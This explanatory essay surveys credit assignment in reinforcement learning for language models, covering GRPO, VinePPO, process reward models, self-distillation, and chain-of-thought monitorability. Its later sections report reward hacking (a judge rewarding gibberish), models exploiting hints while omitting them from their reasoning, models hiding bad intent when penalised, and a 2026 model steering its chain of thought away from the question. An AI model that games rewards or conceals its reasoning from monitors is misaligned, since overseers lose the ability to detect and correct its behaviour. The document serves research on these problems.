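Outcome rewards therefore teach decisive choices quickly and subtle ones very slowly. This suits mathematics surprisingly well. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each reasoning step changed a model's chance of solving a problem, and found that most steps changed it little or not at all. In one example, the model always finishes correctly after a single decisive step.

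Zhang considers using one number for every token a crude approximation that works for shorter answers but becomes less informative as tasks get longer. In a long agent task, for example, a wrong tool call at turn 3 shares its penalty with dozens of correct actions after it.

Karpathy still thinks RL is much better than everything before it, because a model that only imitates people needs an expert's solution to copy, whereas RL needs only a way to check the answer and can find solutions that no person would have thought of. He expects a major change in the algorithms and guesses that the field needs three to five more such changes.

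### How many bits?

Toby Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares how much information a model gets from pretraining text and from a final reward. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, each token of pretraining text provides at most about 16 bits. Once the model predicts well, the figure is nearer 3 bits, because it can already guess most of what comes next. A pass or fail provides at most 1 bit, however long the answer, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token for reasoning chains of more than 10,000 tokens. On tasks at the limit of what OpenAI's o3 could do in 2025, Ord guesses that an attempt took about a million output tokens, which leaves less than one bit per million tokens.

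The arithmetic is sound, and if anything generous to RL. A result that is a pass with probability $p$ carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which reaches 1 only when $p$ is one half. At 25% success, as in the eight-answer example, it is 0.81 bits. The whole group provides at most 6.5 bits, and if each answer has 10,000 tokens, that is about 0.00008 bits per token. At 1% success, a result carries only 0.08 bits. Pretraining at 3 bits per token offers roughly 30,000 times as much as RL on 10,000-token answers, and about three million times as much on million-token tasks.

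These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord notes that a model may fall well short of the limit in pretraining. Much of what it learns there is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, but success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant to that task. Partial marks could also provide more information, though Ord doubts that a model would extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

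A few bits of reward information can greatly improve performance if the model is already capable of the right behaviour. Picking out one of 1,024 strategies takes 10 bits, so in the ideal case 13 answers at 0.81 bits each would be enough, though real training is far less efficient.

A single reward at the end is less adequate when the model has to learn something it doesn't already know. Suppose an agent in a new job must learn a thousand facts about the company's systems, at 10 bits each. That is 10,000 bits, or more than 12,000 pass-or-fail results. The agent will come across most of those facts in documents and error messages, where they are easy to read. But the policy gradient includes terms only for tokens the model wrote, so what the agent reads affects its weights only through the reward for what it did next. For continual learning, this seems a more serious problem than the wrong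 steps in a mathematics answer. An obvious remedy is to train on the text the agent reads as well as on its rewards, though that would no longer be RL alone.

Ord's best guess is that RL has worked so well despite providing so little information because it teaches narrow skills deeply and broad ones poorly. DeepMind's game-playing systems became far better than people at individual games, but training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. He predicts that models trained with more and more RL will show fewer of the unplanned abilities that surprised the developers of GPT-3 and GPT-4. This is a hypothesis, and the information count alone doesn't establish it because it doesn't measure how widely each bit applies.

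### Estimating the value of each step

When every token shares one number, the natural remedy is to estimate a separate number for each step. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which predates GRPO, does this with a critic, a model that predicts the final reward. A step that raises the prediction from 0.2 to 0.9 gets +0.7, and a paragraph of filler that leaves it at 0.9 gets 0.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for such value functions in a podcast interview in November 2025. A model might spend a thousand steps on one approach and then conclude that it is hopeless. With a value function, training can use that conclusion to discourage the decision to try the approach, without waiting for a final answer. Sutskever expected value functions to make RL more efficient, but he also said that anything they achieve could be achieved more slowly without them. On that view, the lack of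 a critic doesn't limit what outcome rewards can teach.

It has been hard to train a critic that predicts well. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested PPO's critic on a 7-billion-parameter model solving competition problems. To estimate the true value of each partial solution, they had the model continue from it 256 times and counted how often it succeeded. They then checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best of five possible next steps. For most of training, it picked the best step only slightly more often than chance. It also often gave high values to hopeless partial solutions and low values to promising ones, even though its predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variation in rewards, which would usually indicate a well-trained critic. Its errors were larger later in the solutions. The researchers suspect that the critic can rely on memorization for early steps, which resemble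 the training data, but not for later ones, which are more varied.

Their own method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with sampling. The state of an unfinished answer is just its text, so the model can continue from that text several times. The share of continuations that reach the right answer is the estimated value of that state. Suppose 2 of 9 continuations succeed before a certain step and 8 of 9 succeed after it. Every token in the step then gets an advantage of $8/9 - 2/9 = +0.67$. If the model makes a mistake in the next step and only 4 of 9 continuations succeed, the tokens in that step get −0.44, even if this particular answer turns out right. VinePPO would therefore make Karpathy's wrong alleys less likely even when they occur in a successful answer, which GRPO cannot do.

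With nine continuations, Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates for the 7-billion-parameter model and 9 times fewer for a model with 1.1 billion. Each update took longer because of the extra text, up to twice as long for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller. VinePPO still reached that accuracy 1.51 times faster overall for the larger model and 3.0 times faster for the smaller. It also beat GRPO on both sets of mathematics problems.

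These results show that GRPO lost little by dropping PPO's critic because the critic ranked steps so poorly. Training improved when the estimates did, so GRPO's success is not evidence that careful credit assignment is unnecessary for language models, although people sometimes read it that way.

It is harder to say how far the method extends. Suppose an answer has $S$ equal steps, and developers sample nine continuations from each step, each about as long as the rest of the answer. The continuations add up to roughly $4.5(S+1)$ times the length of the answer, which is about 50 times for 10 steps and 900 times for 200. Developers can sample from fewer points, but they get coarser credit.

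Agents also change things outside the text. If an agent has deleted a file, feeding the conversation back to the model doesn't bring the file back, and Zhang stresses this difference between restoring the text and restoring the environment. Unless the environment is restored, we may not be able to tell from a log even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent chooses between tools A and B based on a condition that the log leaves out, and succeeds every time. The log would look the same whether A would always have worked and B only when the agent chose it, or the reverse. Averaging over more logs doesn't help, because they don't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

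### Concentrating on fewer tokens

Another approach needs fewer resources: it keeps the single reward but gives some tokens more weight than others. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that a minority of high-entropy tokens drive effective RL for reasoning. Entropy here means the model's uncertainty about what to write next. It is high where an answer could branch, such as between two ways of solving a problem, and low in the middle of a stock phrase.

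Giving every token the same reward is less indiscriminate than Karpathy's description makes it sound, because the gradient is already larger for tokens the model was less sure of. When a model writes a token to which it gave probability $p$, the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$. This is 0.001 for a token with probability 0.999 and 0.7 for a token with probability 0.3, so the same advantage moves the uncertain token's logit 700 times as far. Although GRPO gives every token the same advantage, it leaves the stretches the model was sure of almost unchanged, and leaving them out of the update removes relatively little.

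Uncertainty is still an imperfect guide to which tokens matter, since a model can be unsure which of two synonyms to use. In *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2026) instead look for tokens that bear on correctness. They take an answer the model has written and compute its token probabilities twice, once with the original question and once with an added instruction to give a wrong answer. Each token's weight ranges from near 0 where the two sets of predictions hardly differ to near 1 where they differ most. They report better results than GRPO on image generation and on reasoning about pictures.

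Neither kind of weighting can correct the sign of the reward, because the weights are never negative. A serious error in an answer that came out right still becomes more likely, and if the error happens at a point of high uncertainty, its probability may rise more than it would without weighting. VinePPO can reverse the sign, but generating the continuations takes extra compute.

### Is the token the wrong unit?

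Some researchers go further and argue that RL should treat a whole sentence, reply or turn as the action. This choice makes no difference in plain REINFORCE, but it matters in PPO and GRPO. These methods usually reduce sampling by using each batch of answers for more than one update, so the model drifts away from the copy that generated them. Both methods reweight each token by $\rho_t$, its new probability divided by its old one, and clip this ratio. With the common limit of 0.2, once a good token's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.12, raising it further does not improve the objective.

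GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) applies one ratio to the whole answer. As *HISPO* (2026) sets out, this is the geometric mean of the token ratios,

$$s = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\Bigr)^{1/T}.$$

If an answer has 1,000 tokens and each has become 1% more likely, the product of the token ratios is about 21,000, while $s$ is 1.01. If one token has doubled in probability and the rest haven't changed, $s$ is only 1.0007, because the mean spreads the change over all 1,000 tokens. GSPO clips $s$, so its limit applies to the whole answer, not to single tokens.

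This makes training steadier but doesn't make the credit any finer, because every token in the answer still shares one advantage. *HISPO* criticises GSPO for treating an entire reasoning trace as a single unit. The benefit of the sequence ratio is also uncertain. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment that trained a 30-billion-parameter model with and without the ratio as a weight on the update. The training curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the benefit comes from the clipping.

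Hu and colleagues found a more basic problem with the group average, which is that it stays the same as the chance of success changes during an answer. Suppose a model starts with a 25% chance of success and makes a decisive step that raises it to 90%. If the answer succeeds, the tokens after the step get $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, before any division by the standard deviation, although success was only 0.1 better than expected by then. In plain REINFORCE the extra 0.65 cancels on average, as any baseline does. Once a method clips its ratios, the extra no longer cancels, and the proof that each update improves the model no longer holds. Hu and colleagues show that PPO keeps the guarantee if its critic is perfect, but Kazemnejad and colleagues' tests suggest that its critic is far from perfect. GRPO can still work in practice, but the evidence for that is empirical.

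The choice of unit matters more when an agent takes several turns and the environment responds between them. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trains a critic to estimate the value of whole turns, using data from all of the agent's past attempts. Within each turn, an ordinary token-level policy gradient trains the model, using the critic's value estimate for the finished turn as the reward. In a game of Twenty Questions with 157 possible words, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach a score that took PPO more than 100,000.

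That hundredfold gain comes from more than the switch from tokens to turns, because ArCHer also reuses old data, which PPO discards. Zhou and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer turns. In the worst case, a token-level critic's error is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times that of a turn-level critic, where $\gamma$ is the discount per turn and $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. With a discount of 0.95 and 64 tokens, the factor is 7.6. The main experiments used GPT-2, which is very small by current standards, though one test went up to 7 billion parameters.

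Discounting each token creates a separate problem in multi-turn tasks. With a discount of 0.99 per token, a 64-token reply reduces the value of whatever follows it to 53%, while a 4-token reply reduces it only to 96%. This gives the agent a reason to be brief that is unrelated to the task. A 2024 proposal called action decomposition still assigns a value to each token but applies the discount only between complete actions, so the agent can learn at the token level without being penalized for longer actions.

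SeeUPO, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, updates the last turn first and works backwards, so each update accounts for how the model will handle the rest of the task. Suppose a successful three-turn attempt has an advantage of 0.75, and updating the third turn makes its reply 1.2 times as likely. SeeUPO then trains the second turn with an adjusted advantage of $0.75 \times 1.2 = 0.90$, because the model is now more likely to follow that turn with the reply that led to success. Hu and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this method converges on the best policy without a critic.

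They tested it on two benchmarks in which agents use apps and software tools, with at most ten steps per attempt. The scores are the average percentage of tasks that the models completed:

| Method | Unit | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 15.2 | 30.2 |
| PPO | Token, with critic | 42.8 | 39.4 |
| GRPO | Token | 40.9 | 42.4 |
| GSPO | Sequence | 37.4 | 39.3 |
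| SeeUPO | Turn, last to first | 53.1 | 60.8 |

GSPO did worse than GRPO on both models, so using a larger unit did not help by itself. The gain came with a method that passes information between turns. One team tested its own method on mid-sized models and short tasks, so the results may not hold for agents that work for hours. Still, ArCHer and SeeUPO both generate text one token at a time and learn from task outcomes, and they show that developers can get much more out of that signal than GRPO does. This weakens step 2 as an argument against token-level RL in general.

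### Learning by analysing a failure

All of these methods turn experience into a number before they learn from it. *Against RL*, an essay from Elicit, a company that builds AI research tools, objects to this. It borrows the psychological distinction between fast, intuitive System 1 and slow, deliberate System 2. It argues that reasoning models now use System 2 to answer questions, but their training is still System 1 because a fixed, simple rule turns each result into an update.

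In Elicit's example, a team launches a new feature that few users adopt, and asks what went wrong. Tests on a prototype had already made it unlikely that users never wanted the feature, but it may have run more slowly in production than in testing. If so, the team can ask why and change how it plans the next launch. The team can learn a good deal from this one failure, including which conclusions *not* to draw. GRPO would need a group of launches to compare, and would then lower the probability of everything the team did in the ones that failed, including the prototype tests.

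The argument is strongest where experience is hard to collect. A company can't launch the same feature a million times, whereas a computer can generate a million attempts at a mathematics problem. Elicit accepts that RL can still produce many more gains in areas that developers can simulate well, but objects to using it as the foundation for systems that must operate over long periods and improve through real-world experience.

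An analysis can also be wrong. The team may blame slow performance when the real cause was the price, and so learn the wrong lesson. A pass or fail result contains very little information, but it doesn't depend on the model's own explanation. A model could use both by writing an analysis of its failure, trying again with that analysis in context, and receiving a reward if the second attempt succeeds. Training would then favour the kinds of analysis that help, and since the analysis consists of tokens, this would still be token-level RL.

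Karpathy wants something similar, a stage of review after each solution. He says he has begun to see papers that attempt it, but when he spoke to Patel, he had not seen anyone convincingly show it working at the scale of a leading laboratory. Elicit doesn't have a worked-out method either. It expects deliberate updates to be difficult as long as a model's knowledge is stored in opaque matrices of numbers. It suggests that the larger system around the model could do the learning instead, while the model's weights stay fixed.

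## Why is it hard to grade a chain of thought step by step?

A separate grader could do the reviewing that Karpathy wants by scoring each step of the chain of thought. According to step 3 of the argument, nobody can do this reliably. An advocate can then argue that only the reward for the final outcome remains, that this reward is too sparse for tasks that last for days, and that token-level RL therefore cannot train a model to do them.

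This inference is about grades as a training signal, not about whether people can read the reasoning or trust it as a record of how the model reached its answer.

### How a process reward model works

An outcome reward model takes a question and a complete solution and predicts the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model makes a prediction for every step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines this prediction as $p_t = \text{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}], x_t)$, the probability that step $x_t$ is correct given the question $q$ and the steps before it.

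The best-known example is OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), in which a model based on GPT-4 solved competition mathematics problems with one step per line. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. This produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly chose to label solutions that their current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because the reward model must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

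The score for a whole solution is the product of its step probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82. If one step drops to 0.10, the score falls to 0.08, and that step's low probability shows where the solution went wrong.

Lightman and colleagues tested the reward model by having it choose the best of many solutions to the same problem. It chose correctly on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It scored 72.9% on recent school examinations and competitions when choosing from 100 solutions per problem, against 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had learned from different data, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, which the large process reward model labelled in place of humans. Training on step labels still gave better results than training on outcome labels at every amount of data.

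However, this study did not use the step grades to train a model with RL. The reward model only chose among finished solutions, so the model that wrote them could not learn which steps it scored highly.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on it

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process rewards in RL while developing its R1 reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for dropping them.

The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. Lightman and colleagues had avoided this problem by training their model to put each step on its own line, but a long chain of thought contains half-formed ideas, repetitions and changes of plan.

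It was also hard to tell whether a step was correct. Human labelling was too slow to scale up, and automatic labelling by models might not be good enough. Even a wrong step can be useful. If a model tries an approach, sees that it fails and moves on, a grader that marks the failed attempt as incorrect discourages the exploration needed to solve hard problems.

The last reason was reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the developers wanted. DeepSeek considered this inevitable once a learned model graded the steps. Retraining the grader would take more computing power and complicate the process. The company still found process reward models good at reranking finished answers, which fits Lightman and colleagues' results. But it found that their benefit in large-scale RL did not justify the extra computation.

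DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used to explore possible moves in Go. The model split its answers into parts, and a value model guided the search through possible continuations. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend from each point, which could leave the model stuck with a mediocre solution. The value model was also hard to train, much like the PPO critic that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested.

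DeepSeek warns that these failures do not show that the methods cannot work. It gives no measurements for either attempt, so we can't tell how close either came to working.

### A judge that gave nonsense full marks

Karpathy told Patel that process supervision had not replaced outcome rewards because nobody has an obvious way to automate partial credit, whereas comparing a final answer with the correct one is simple. Many laboratories ask a language model to judge the partial solution, but such a judge has billions of parameters, and RL will almost certainly find inputs that fool it. Karpathy thinks RL against such a judge may work for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

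In Karpathy's example, the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score, as if the model had solved all of mathematics. Its solutions began normally and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge's training data contained nothing like this, and it gave the solutions full marks. Developers can add the nonsense to that data with a score of zero, but the new judge will have other weaknesses. Karpathy expects these to get harder to find after a few rounds of retraining, though he isn't sure.

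The judge in this story seems to have graded whole solutions. The reward model in a case DeepSeek documents also graded whole responses, scoring them for helpfulness. The reward kept rising during training while the language model's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, got worse. So learned judges in general have this weakness, and outcome rewards share it whenever a learned judge decides whether the outcome was good.

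Grading each step gives a model more ways to cheat. If training adds up the grades, the model can raise its score by padding its answer, since forty trivial steps at 0.95 total 38 points and five total only 4.75. If training multiplies the grades, the model scores higher by writing fewer steps, since five steps at 0.98 score 0.90 and fifty score 0.36. Developers can avoid both problems by crediting each step with how much it changes the estimated chance of success, as VinePPO does. These changes add up to the last estimate minus the first, however many steps there are, so padding doesn't raise the total. The model can still gain by getting the judge to make the last estimate too high.

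Another option is to replace the learned judge with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that process reward models can be gamed, which brings back a weakness that checkable answers had removed. It proposes building solutions from operations with declared types, so that software can check every step. A type check is much harder to fool than a learned judge, but it only works on reasoning with a formal structure, and a step can pass it without helping to solve the problem.

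### Strong reasoning without step grades

DeepSeek's main result is stronger evidence against the inference than its failures are for it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, using GRPO with rewards for a correct final answer and for following a simple format, but did not grade its reasoning. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, which suggests that the model learned to check its own steps because doing so led to more correct answers.

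This worked for answers of up to 65,536 tokens, the limit later in training. It also depended on a capable starting model. DeepSeek had tried the same approach on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and had seen no meaningful improvement on the exam.

Steps may also be hard to grade only temporarily. DeepSeek and Karpathy described the graders available by 2025, and a better language model should make a better grader. But the model in training will also get better at finding the grader's weaknesses, and neither DeepSeek nor Karpathy measured which improves faster.

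### Rewards when no program can check the answer

Some methods of grading steps also fail without an answer key. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four methods that label steps automatically by Monte Carlo estimation. They sample continuations as VinePPO does, so they need a way to check the results. People can label steps without an answer key, but Lightman and colleagues note that this is as much work as judging the whole solution, because the labeller has to look for the first mistake either way.

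Language models can judge answers more reliably when they have something to compare them with. DeepSeek found that a model judge resisted reward hacking when it compared a short answer with a reference, but that this did not extend well to long-form writing. Rubrics are meant to make longer answers easier to judge by giving the model a list of specific questions. For a medical answer, the rubric might ask whether it names the right drug, states the dose and warns about an interaction. This makes partial credit easier to automate. The judge is still a language model, though, and an answer can meet every item and still be bad advice.

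A chain of thought can also be rewarded without a judge. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, studied rewards based on the probability of a reference answer. The model writes a chain of thought $z$ for a prompt $p$, and the training program calculates the probability the model then assigns to the reference answer $a^*$. The reward is either that probability, $\pi_\theta(a^* \mid p, z)$, or its logarithm.

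The logarithm matters for long answers. Suppose a reference proof has 500 tokens and better reasoning raises the average log-probability per token from −1.3 to −1.1. The probability of the whole proof rises from about $10^{-282}$ to $10^{-239}$, but both are effectively zero. Its log-probability rises by 100, which is a usable signal.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested these rewards on two small models. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Lower perplexity is better because it means the model assigns a higher probability to the reference proofs.

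| Training | Correct on mathematics problems (%) | Perplexity on proofs | Length of reasoning on proofs (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 3.62 | 474 |
| RL, right or wrong | 42.7 | – | – |
| RL, probability | 44.2 | 3.62 | 470 |
| RL, log-probability | 43.3 | 3.04 | 9 |
| Imitating reference answers, no reasoning | 14.4 | 3.04 | 5 |

On problems with short answers, both new rewards did slightly better than marking answers right or wrong, provided the model always chose its most likely next token. When it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, log-probability training did clearly worse than ordinary RL (34.7% against 41.4%).

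The model learned nothing from the probability reward on proofs. It did learn from the log-probability reward, but it almost stopped reasoning and did no better than a model trained to imitate the reference proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried penalising short reasoning and keeping the model closer to its original behaviour, which preserved the chain of thought but hurt performance. They also tried a warm start, in which the model first practised writing proofs after a chain of thought. This kept the reasoning too, but performance only matched imitation. They note that an earlier team eventually beat imitation on long answers with a related reward, after training for about ten times as long.

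The log-probability reward works on tasks without a checker, but there is little evidence that it teaches a model to reason on such tasks. It also needs a reference answer, and it doesn't solve the problem of grading steps because it gives the whole chain of thought a single score.

### Letting a model mark its own tokens

Many tasks return more than a pass or a fail. A program that crashes produces an error message, which often says what went wrong and on which line. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use this text to give every token its own score without a separate grader. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), works as follows:

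1. The model answers a question $x$ and receives feedback $f$.
2. The same model reads the question again, this time with the feedback, and recalculates the probability of each token in its original answer.
3. Training makes a token more likely if the feedback raised its probability, and less likely if the feedback lowered it.

The advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

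In one of their examples, the model has to write a function that returns all numbers up to $n$, and its code includes $n$ itself. The feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the model originally gave the token that causes the error a probability of 0.9, but gives it only 0.3 after reading the feedback. The token's advantage is $\log(0.3/0.9) = -1.10$. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect have an advantage of about zero. The method needs no definition of a step and no human labels, and it generates no extra text.

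Hübotter and colleagues reported that SDPO scored 48.8% on a set of competitive programming problems, against 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many answers. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was another attempt that had succeeded, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. Unlike GRPO, SDPO can also learn when every attempt has failed, by using the error messages. On very hard programming questions, this let the model find a solution with about a third as many attempts.

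Later tests were much less favourable to SDPO. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, noticed that the original coding experiment had trained and tested the model on the same problems, holding back only some of the test cases. They repeated it on three models, using separate problems for training and testing. GRPO raised accuracy on the new problems by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 percentage points, while SDPO lowered it by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9. Even on the training problems, GRPO overtook SDPO on two of the models after about 160 training steps. The original comparison had stopped at around 80.

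The pattern was similar in science. Training on chemistry with SDPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7%, compared with 68.9% for GRPO. But the model's average score on biology, physics, materials science and tool use fell by 16.6 points with SDPO, while it rose by 1.6 with GRPO. SDPO can teach a narrow skill quickly while weakening others.

The mathematics helps to explain why. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that imitating a teacher moves the weights in the same direction as the policy gradient if the teacher has the form

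$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, this teacher multiplies the probability of each right answer relative to the wrong ones by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the model's other relative probabilities unchanged. SDPO is based on the assumption that the model approximates this teacher when shown feedback. In measurements on Qwen3 models, self-distillation updates matched the policy gradient on new problems less closely than GRPO updates did, and often pointed away from it.

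*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026), from Salesforce AI Research, points out that the token scores measure how extra information changes the model's predictions, whereas credit assignment requires measuring how changing a token would affect the result. A model that has seen the solution may prefer another wording or another valid method, in which case harmless tokens that it would have written differently get negative scores. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports that on competition mathematics, such scores distinguished correct from incorrect answers only slightly better than chance, and training with them did worse than RL with outcome rewards alone. On biology questions, the scores were informative and the model learned.

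A teacher that already knows the answer also has little need to write "wait" or try another approach. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) finds that imitating such a teacher can make models worse at searching in long chains of thought, a behaviour R1-Zero had learned from outcome rewards. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, reports relative losses of up to 17% in reasoning models. It describes a full solution as the riskiest thing to show the teacher, because the model may memorise it, and error messages as safer, because they reveal less.

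Some of these problems may be fixable. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) argues that SDPO can ignore how a token affects later tokens, and proposes an update that accounts for this. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) draws on evidence that finding an error can require reasoning, which a model cannot write out if it only recalculates probabilities. The paper proposes giving the teacher a written critique. Developers could also keep GRPO's reward and use the teacher only to set each token's weight, which Adhinarta and colleagues did not test.

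Self-distillation could in principle work without a checker, because a user's complaint or a colleague's comments could serve as feedback. The main results don't show this, since they come from code, science questions and tool calls, all of which a program could score.

### Tasks that last for days

The last claim in the inference is that outcome rewards are too sparse for very long tasks. R1-Zero doesn't settle this, because a task that takes days can be many times longer than its longest answers. An agent's steps are also harder to grade. As *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers have to estimate its value from how the task turned out. Of the 42 papers on credit assignment that Zhang examined in full, 32 proposed ways to deal with unreliable or missing checks on intermediate steps. He treats scores from process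 reward models and judges as only a proxy for credit unless researchers test them against what happens when the model continues from the scored step.

Suppose a model succeeds at a three-day task once in 100 attempts, and developers run 16 attempts at a time, the group size that DeepSeek used for R1. Each group takes 48 days of agent time. The chance that all 16 attempts fail is $0.99^{16}$, or 85%, and when they do, the model learns nothing from that group under GRPO.

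But a long task usually has intermediate results that developers can check without grading the reasoning. For example, a software project has to compile, pass its first tests and then handle real data. Suppose the three-day task has ten milestones and the model passes each one 63% of the time, which again gives it about a 1% chance of finishing. The chance that all 16 attempts have the same result at the first milestone is about 0.06%, so almost every group gives the model something to learn from. Developers therefore get useful rewards much sooner, even though the chance of finishing is the same.

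The inference therefore fails for long tasks that divide into checkable parts, even if nobody learns to grade a chain of thought. It remains plausible for work such as choosing a research direction, where early results can look good for months before anyone finds out the idea was wrong.

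## What do unreadable or unfaithful chains of thought show?

A chain of thought can be hard to supervise even if nobody tries to grade it, because the text may not show what the model is doing. It is illegible if readers can't follow it, and unfaithful if they can follow it but it leaves out or misstates what led to the answer. Both problems make a model less monitorable, meaning that a person or another model reading the text is less likely to notice misbehaviour.

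When a model gets better at a task while its reasoning gets harder to read, training may have directed it toward the result more than the wording, which would count against step 1 of the argument. Unreadable reasoning therefore does not necessarily mean that RL is reinforcing meaningless text.

### Reasoning that drifts away from English

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's ungraded chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The developers first trained R1 on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. They also added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. This reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered the model's performance.

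Little in R1-Zero's training kept its reasoning close to ordinary prose. DeepSeek penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy, but the penalty was small. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, about 25 times in 10,400 steps, so small changes could add up to a large one.

Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) looked for the same problem in 14 reasoning models. The models other than Anthropic's Claude often produced passages that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave their final answers in readable prose. Harder questions made the reasoning less legible. When Jose forced a model to answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%. But when a model answered the same question many times, its more legible attempts were no more or less accurate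 than the others.

### Reasons that the text leaves out

Readable reasoning can still be misleading. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

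The researchers also tested how outcome-based RL affects faithfulness. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. They then trained models in six environments where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

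OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for expressing bad intentions can teach it to hide them while it continues to misbehave. The company therefore tries not to supervise the chain of thought. Its chief scientist argues in the essay *An Alien Mind* that if training rewards only the outcome, the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly so that nobody would later feel pressure to make it look good.

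*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, called monitoring models' chains of thought imperfect but promising. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) gave two reasons why it had worked. The design of transformers, the networks behind most language models, forces them to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and the models were bad at suppressing information in that reasoning even when told to. By September 2026 both reasons had weakened.

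### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that its chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some empty or nearly so, which left out evidence that a monitor needed. On several tests, the gap with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length. The gap remained on two tests in which a change that the testers made to the task affected Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the change, much as in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

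Astra is also much better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, while Astra's rate was 60.9%. One question asked for the official known as the "masked man on the white horse", and the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

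The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured how well Astra solves competition mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. Astra's 50% time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. The institute could generally understand the reasoning Astra did write, but found it more compressed than earlier models' reasoning and more likely to contain phrases with no clear meaning.

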